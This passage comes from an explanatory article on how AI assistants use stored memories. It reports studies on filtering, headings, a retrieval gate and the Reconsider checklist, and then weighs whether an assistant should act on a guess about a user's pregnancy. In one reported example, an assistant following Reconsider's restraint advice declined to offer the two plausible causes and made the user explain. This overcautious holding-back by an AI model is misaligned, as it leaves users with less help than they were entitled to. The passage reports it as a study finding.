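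*HEAMS* measured how many permitted facts MilaMem, a research prototype of a memory system, lost when it followed rules about what to store. The test used 96 one-sentence facts and 12 rules, such as "Do not retain the user's health information," each banning one category. A language model checked each fact against the rule before MilaMem saved it. Without a rule, MilaMem could later recall every permitted fact and possibly every banned one. With the rules, it recalled at most 15.6 percent of the banned facts but only 84.5 percent of the permitted ones. Ordinary conversation is probably harder to sort, because people rarely put one fact in each sentence.

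### Limiting what the model sees

An assistant's software still has to decide which conversations a saved memory should affect. In PersistBench, models received all the entries in one list and often used irrelevant ones. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the same entries but had a language model sort them under headings such as "Health", "Employment" and "Schedule" before the software put them into the prompt.

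When seven models tested on PersistBench were given memories as a plain list, they let memories from one area of life affect an unrelated answer in 56.2 percent of cases on average. Sorting memories under eleven fixed headings reduced this by 5.7 percentage points. Letting the sorting model add its own headings, such as "Family", reduced it by 8.8 points. The models also failed slightly fewer of the questions that required memories, 20.7 percent instead of 23.3 percent. Adding subheadings reduced the effect of unrelated memories by only 4.2 points.

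This improvement is easy to make, but it would still leave leakage at about 47 percent on a test designed to cause it. Filtering entries by similar wording reduced leakage to 24.4 percent, but models again failed many of the questions that needed a memory (71.3 percent). Headings hardly affected sycophancy, which stayed at around 95 percent, probably because a user's mistaken belief about medicine belongs under the same heading as a medical question.

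The method works best for entries that clearly belong to one area of life, and the dinner request doesn't clearly belong to one. A restriction on alcohol and raw fish could go under "Health" or "Personal", and the assistant needs it for the work trip either way. Filing it under "Health" might encourage the guess about pregnancy by suggesting that the diet has a medical reason.

A gate removes some entries before the model can read them, whereas headings leave them all readable. *HEAMS* tested a gate on 729 tasks similar to those in CIMemories, in which an assistant writes a message to someone on the user's behalf. When MilaMem retrieved an entry, a second language model checked it against the task and let sensitive information through only if the task clearly needed it.

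| Setup | Private details leaked | Helpful answers | Helpful answers with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.2% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Most recent entries, unfiltered | 50.8% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| MilaMem | 35.3% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the gate | 16.7% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

The last two rows show that the gate more than halved the share of private details that leaked and lowered the share of helpful answers by about five points. Among the helpful answers, the proportion without a leak rose from 41 to 66 percent. Comparing the gated system with the second row would overstate both the gate's protection and the loss of helpfulness it caused, because MilaMem without the gate already leaked less and helped less than the system in that row.

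The first row shows that if any leak spoils an answer, the assistant with no memory did slightly better than all five ungated memory systems in the test, including three published ones. This scoring is harsh, because many users would accept a small leak in return for a useful letter. But a company that measured only helpfulness would have chosen one of the systems that leaked most.

The gate still let through at least one private detail in 32 percent of tasks. It also accepts or rejects whole entries, much as FENCE does with whole conversations. *HEAMS* ran each setup once and used an older language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge the results. All the tasks involved writing to other people, so they don't show how well a gate would stop an assistant from bringing up an old worry with the user.

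### Reconsider: five checks before using a memory

In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) studied that problem by interviewing 14 users of AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, partner or fictional character. They interviewed eight of them specifically about memory. One user had mentioned feeling low, and two days later got the message "are you okay?" while happily singing karaoke. Another wanted an iced drink, but the companion brought up an old preference for avoiding cold ones. A third thought the companion had remembered a passing mood for too long, and that one week would have been enough.

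The same people also liked being remembered. One praised a companion for asking whether a batch of jasmine had dried yet, a question that returned to a shared activity without announcing that the companion remembered it. Another liked a character who silently repeated a familiar gesture. They disagreed more about how a companion should handle particular memories than about whether it should remember. One wanted it to ask before using them, while others mainly wanted to be able to edit or delete what it had stored.

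Guo and colleagues turned these interviews into Reconsider, a set of instructions that a model reads along with the user's history and message. For each remembered item, the model goes through five checks in order:

1. Validity: whose information is it, how old is it, and is it still true?
2. Permission: has the user closed the subject or asked the assistant to check before using it?
3. Added value: would the answer be worse without it?
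4. Present justification: is there a reason to use it now?
5. Scope: does it support the conclusion the model wants to draw?

A high score on one check can't make up for failing another. For example, the model can't use a forbidden memory just because it would be very helpful. After the checks, the model can ignore the item, let it shape the answer silently, mention it, or ask the user before using it. It should ask when the item would probably help but permission is unclear, and the question must be easy to decline and must not reveal the information.

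Suppose the assistant planning the work trip has an entry saying that the user asked for dinners without alcohol or raw fish. The entry passes the first two checks if it is recent and the user hasn't restricted it. It would also improve the choice of restaurants, which the user is making now. The assistant can therefore pick places with cooked dishes without mentioning the entry. But the entry supports only a conclusion about food, so a guess that the user is pregnant fails the fifth check. To learn more, the assistant can ask whether there is anything else to plan around, rather than "Is this because you're pregnant?", which would reveal the guess.

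Reconsider also says an assistant needs permission to use information even when it doesn't mention it. If a user has told the assistant to stop mentioning something, the assistant shouldn't hint at it or silently rely on it. This is stricter than ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button.

### How well Reconsider works

The researchers wrote 80 situations based on the eight interviews about memory. Five models each answered every situation twice, once with Reconsider and once with the same history and a few brief rules. Two other models, GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, judged the 400 pairs without knowing which answer was which. The score is

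net = (wins − losses) / pairs

and ties count as pairs. GPT-6 Pro preferred Reconsider in 146 pairs and the ordinary answer in 85, so its net score was 61/400, or about 15 percentage points. The table gives the scores for each model that wrote the answers.

| Model | Judged by GPT-6 Pro | Judged by Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | −6.2 | +17.5 |
| Claude | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Gemini | +21.2 | +38.8 |
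| Grok | +17.5 | +17.5 |
| DeepSeek | +41.2 | +35.0 |
| All five | +15.3 | +22.8 |

According to both judges, Reconsider clearly helped DeepSeek and Gemini. The results for Claude could be due to chance, and the judges disagreed about GPT. When both judges picked a winner, they picked the same one only 68 percent of the time.

Much of the improvement may have had little to do with memory, because Reconsider's instructions also include general advice on conversation and style, and the ordinary answers were written without it. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with DeepSeek and Claude, in which both sets of answers were written with the general advice but only one with the memory rules. The net scores were 5.6 and 7.5 points. In the main test, the same two models had together gained about 22 points from one judge and 20 from the other. The second comparison was small, but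 it suggests that the memory rules account for less than half of the gain.

People have not yet compared the answers, but the researchers plan to have experienced users of AI companions judge all 400 pairs. AI judges were poor at predicting people's choices in the 87-person comparison of answers with and without memory. The researchers also based the test situations on the same interviews they had used to design the checks.

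One published example shows what the instructions change. A user who had worried about an exam for weeks said it had gone well and wanted a relaxing evening. Without Reconsider, DeepSeek suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the fear of failing, which brought both back into the conversation. With Reconsider, it mentioned only that the user could let go of some tension, and both judges preferred this response.

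In the other, a user can't sleep because of "that thing". The history includes a delayed project and a lease renewal, and in its ordinary answer Grok asked which of the two was the problem. With Reconsider, Grok said it couldn't guess and asked the user to explain. Both judges preferred the ordinary answer. The instructions allowed Grok to offer the two possibilities, so Grok misapplied them, but the example shows how advice to hold back can make an assistant less useful.

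Reconsider also leaves all the history in the prompt, so a gate like the one in *HEAMS* would enforce a ban better. The five checks are more useful for the entries that remain, where the assistant must often decide whether to mention something rather than whether to know it.

### Weighing the guess about pregnancy

The checks rule out some uses, but they don't say how likely a guess has to be before an assistant acts on it. A simple sum can help with that. Let *p* be the chance that the guess is right, *b* the benefit if it is, *c* the cost if it is wrong, and *d* the cost of showing the user that the assistant inferred it. Acting on the guess is worthwhile if

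*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c* + *d*

Here *b* should include only what the guess adds beyond the facts the user has stated. The assistant can choose cooked food and skip the winery without guessing, so *b* covers extras such as shorter flights and the airline's rules for pregnant passengers.

The numbers below are invented, and the scale is arbitrary. Suppose *p* is 0.7, a high estimate given that the only evidence is two things the user avoids.

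| Option | *b* | *c* | *d* | *p* × *b* | (1 − *p*) × *c* + *d* | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the pregnancy | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | No |
| Use the guess silently, discovery unlikely | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Use the guess silently, discovery likely | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.75 | No |

Mentioning the pregnancy helps the user more than using the guess silently, because the assistant can explain the airline's rules. It also does more harm if the guess is wrong, especially if the user forwards the plan to colleagues. A wrong guess used silently leaves the user with a slightly worse choice of flights.

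Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest value of *p* at which acting breaks even:

*p* = (*c* + *d*) / (*b* + *c*)

This threshold is 0.8 for mentioning the pregnancy, 0.4 for using it silently when discovery is unlikely, and about 0.73 for using it silently when discovery is likely. If the real chance that the user is pregnant were 0.3, it would fall below all three thresholds.

The second and third rows differ only in *d*. For silent use, *d* is the chance that the user finds out multiplied by how much they would mind. If they would mind by 2 units, *d* is 0.1 when the chance of discovery is 5 percent and 0.6 when it is 30 percent. Making *d* depend on discovery is a serious flaw, because a company could make silent use look worthwhile just by hiding it better, as with hidden data collection in advertising.

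A company can remove that incentive by calculating *d* as if the user were certain to find out. In the example, *d* would then be 2, and silent use would fail the test by a wide margin. Under the same test, an assistant could still silently leave nuts out of a recipe for someone who had told it about a nut allergy.

Asking avoids most of this. The assistant could say, "Is there anything I should plan around, such as flight length or medical needs?" Suppose a pregnant user would mention a relevant need half the time, the benefit would again be 2, and the time and annoyance of being asked would subtract 0.2 for every user. The expected gain would be 0.7 × 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.5, slightly more than the 0.45 from silent use when discovery is unlikely. The other two options lose value. Users can also ask for short flights without giving a reason, and the question may help someone with a bad back.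 But the time and annoyance add up if an assistant asks similar questions in every conversation, so asking makes most sense when the answer would change the plan.

The sum counts only effects on the user, although a forwarded itinerary could also reveal something about a partner. Averaging can also hide rare but severe harm, such as the distress caused by a cheerful remark about the baby after a miscarriage. Finally, *b* must include only benefits to the user, because almost any guess could pass if a company also counted its advertising revenue.

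Some objections to inference apply no matter how useful the inference would be. Someone who believes in opacity respect, for example, would say that an assistant shouldn't assess whether a user is fit to make their own decisions. Similarly, a large benefit shouldn't justify guessing about a user's health after they've told the assistant not to. The assistant should therefore apply its bans and the user's instructions first, and weigh benefits against harms only in the cases they leave open.

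The hardest number to find is *d*, since nobody has measured how much users mind particular guesses by their assistants. A company could show some users what its assistant had inferred about them and ask how they felt, but this would expose them to the discomfort it was trying to measure. It would be fairer to explain first that the assistant makes such inferences, then let people decide whether to see the ones about them.
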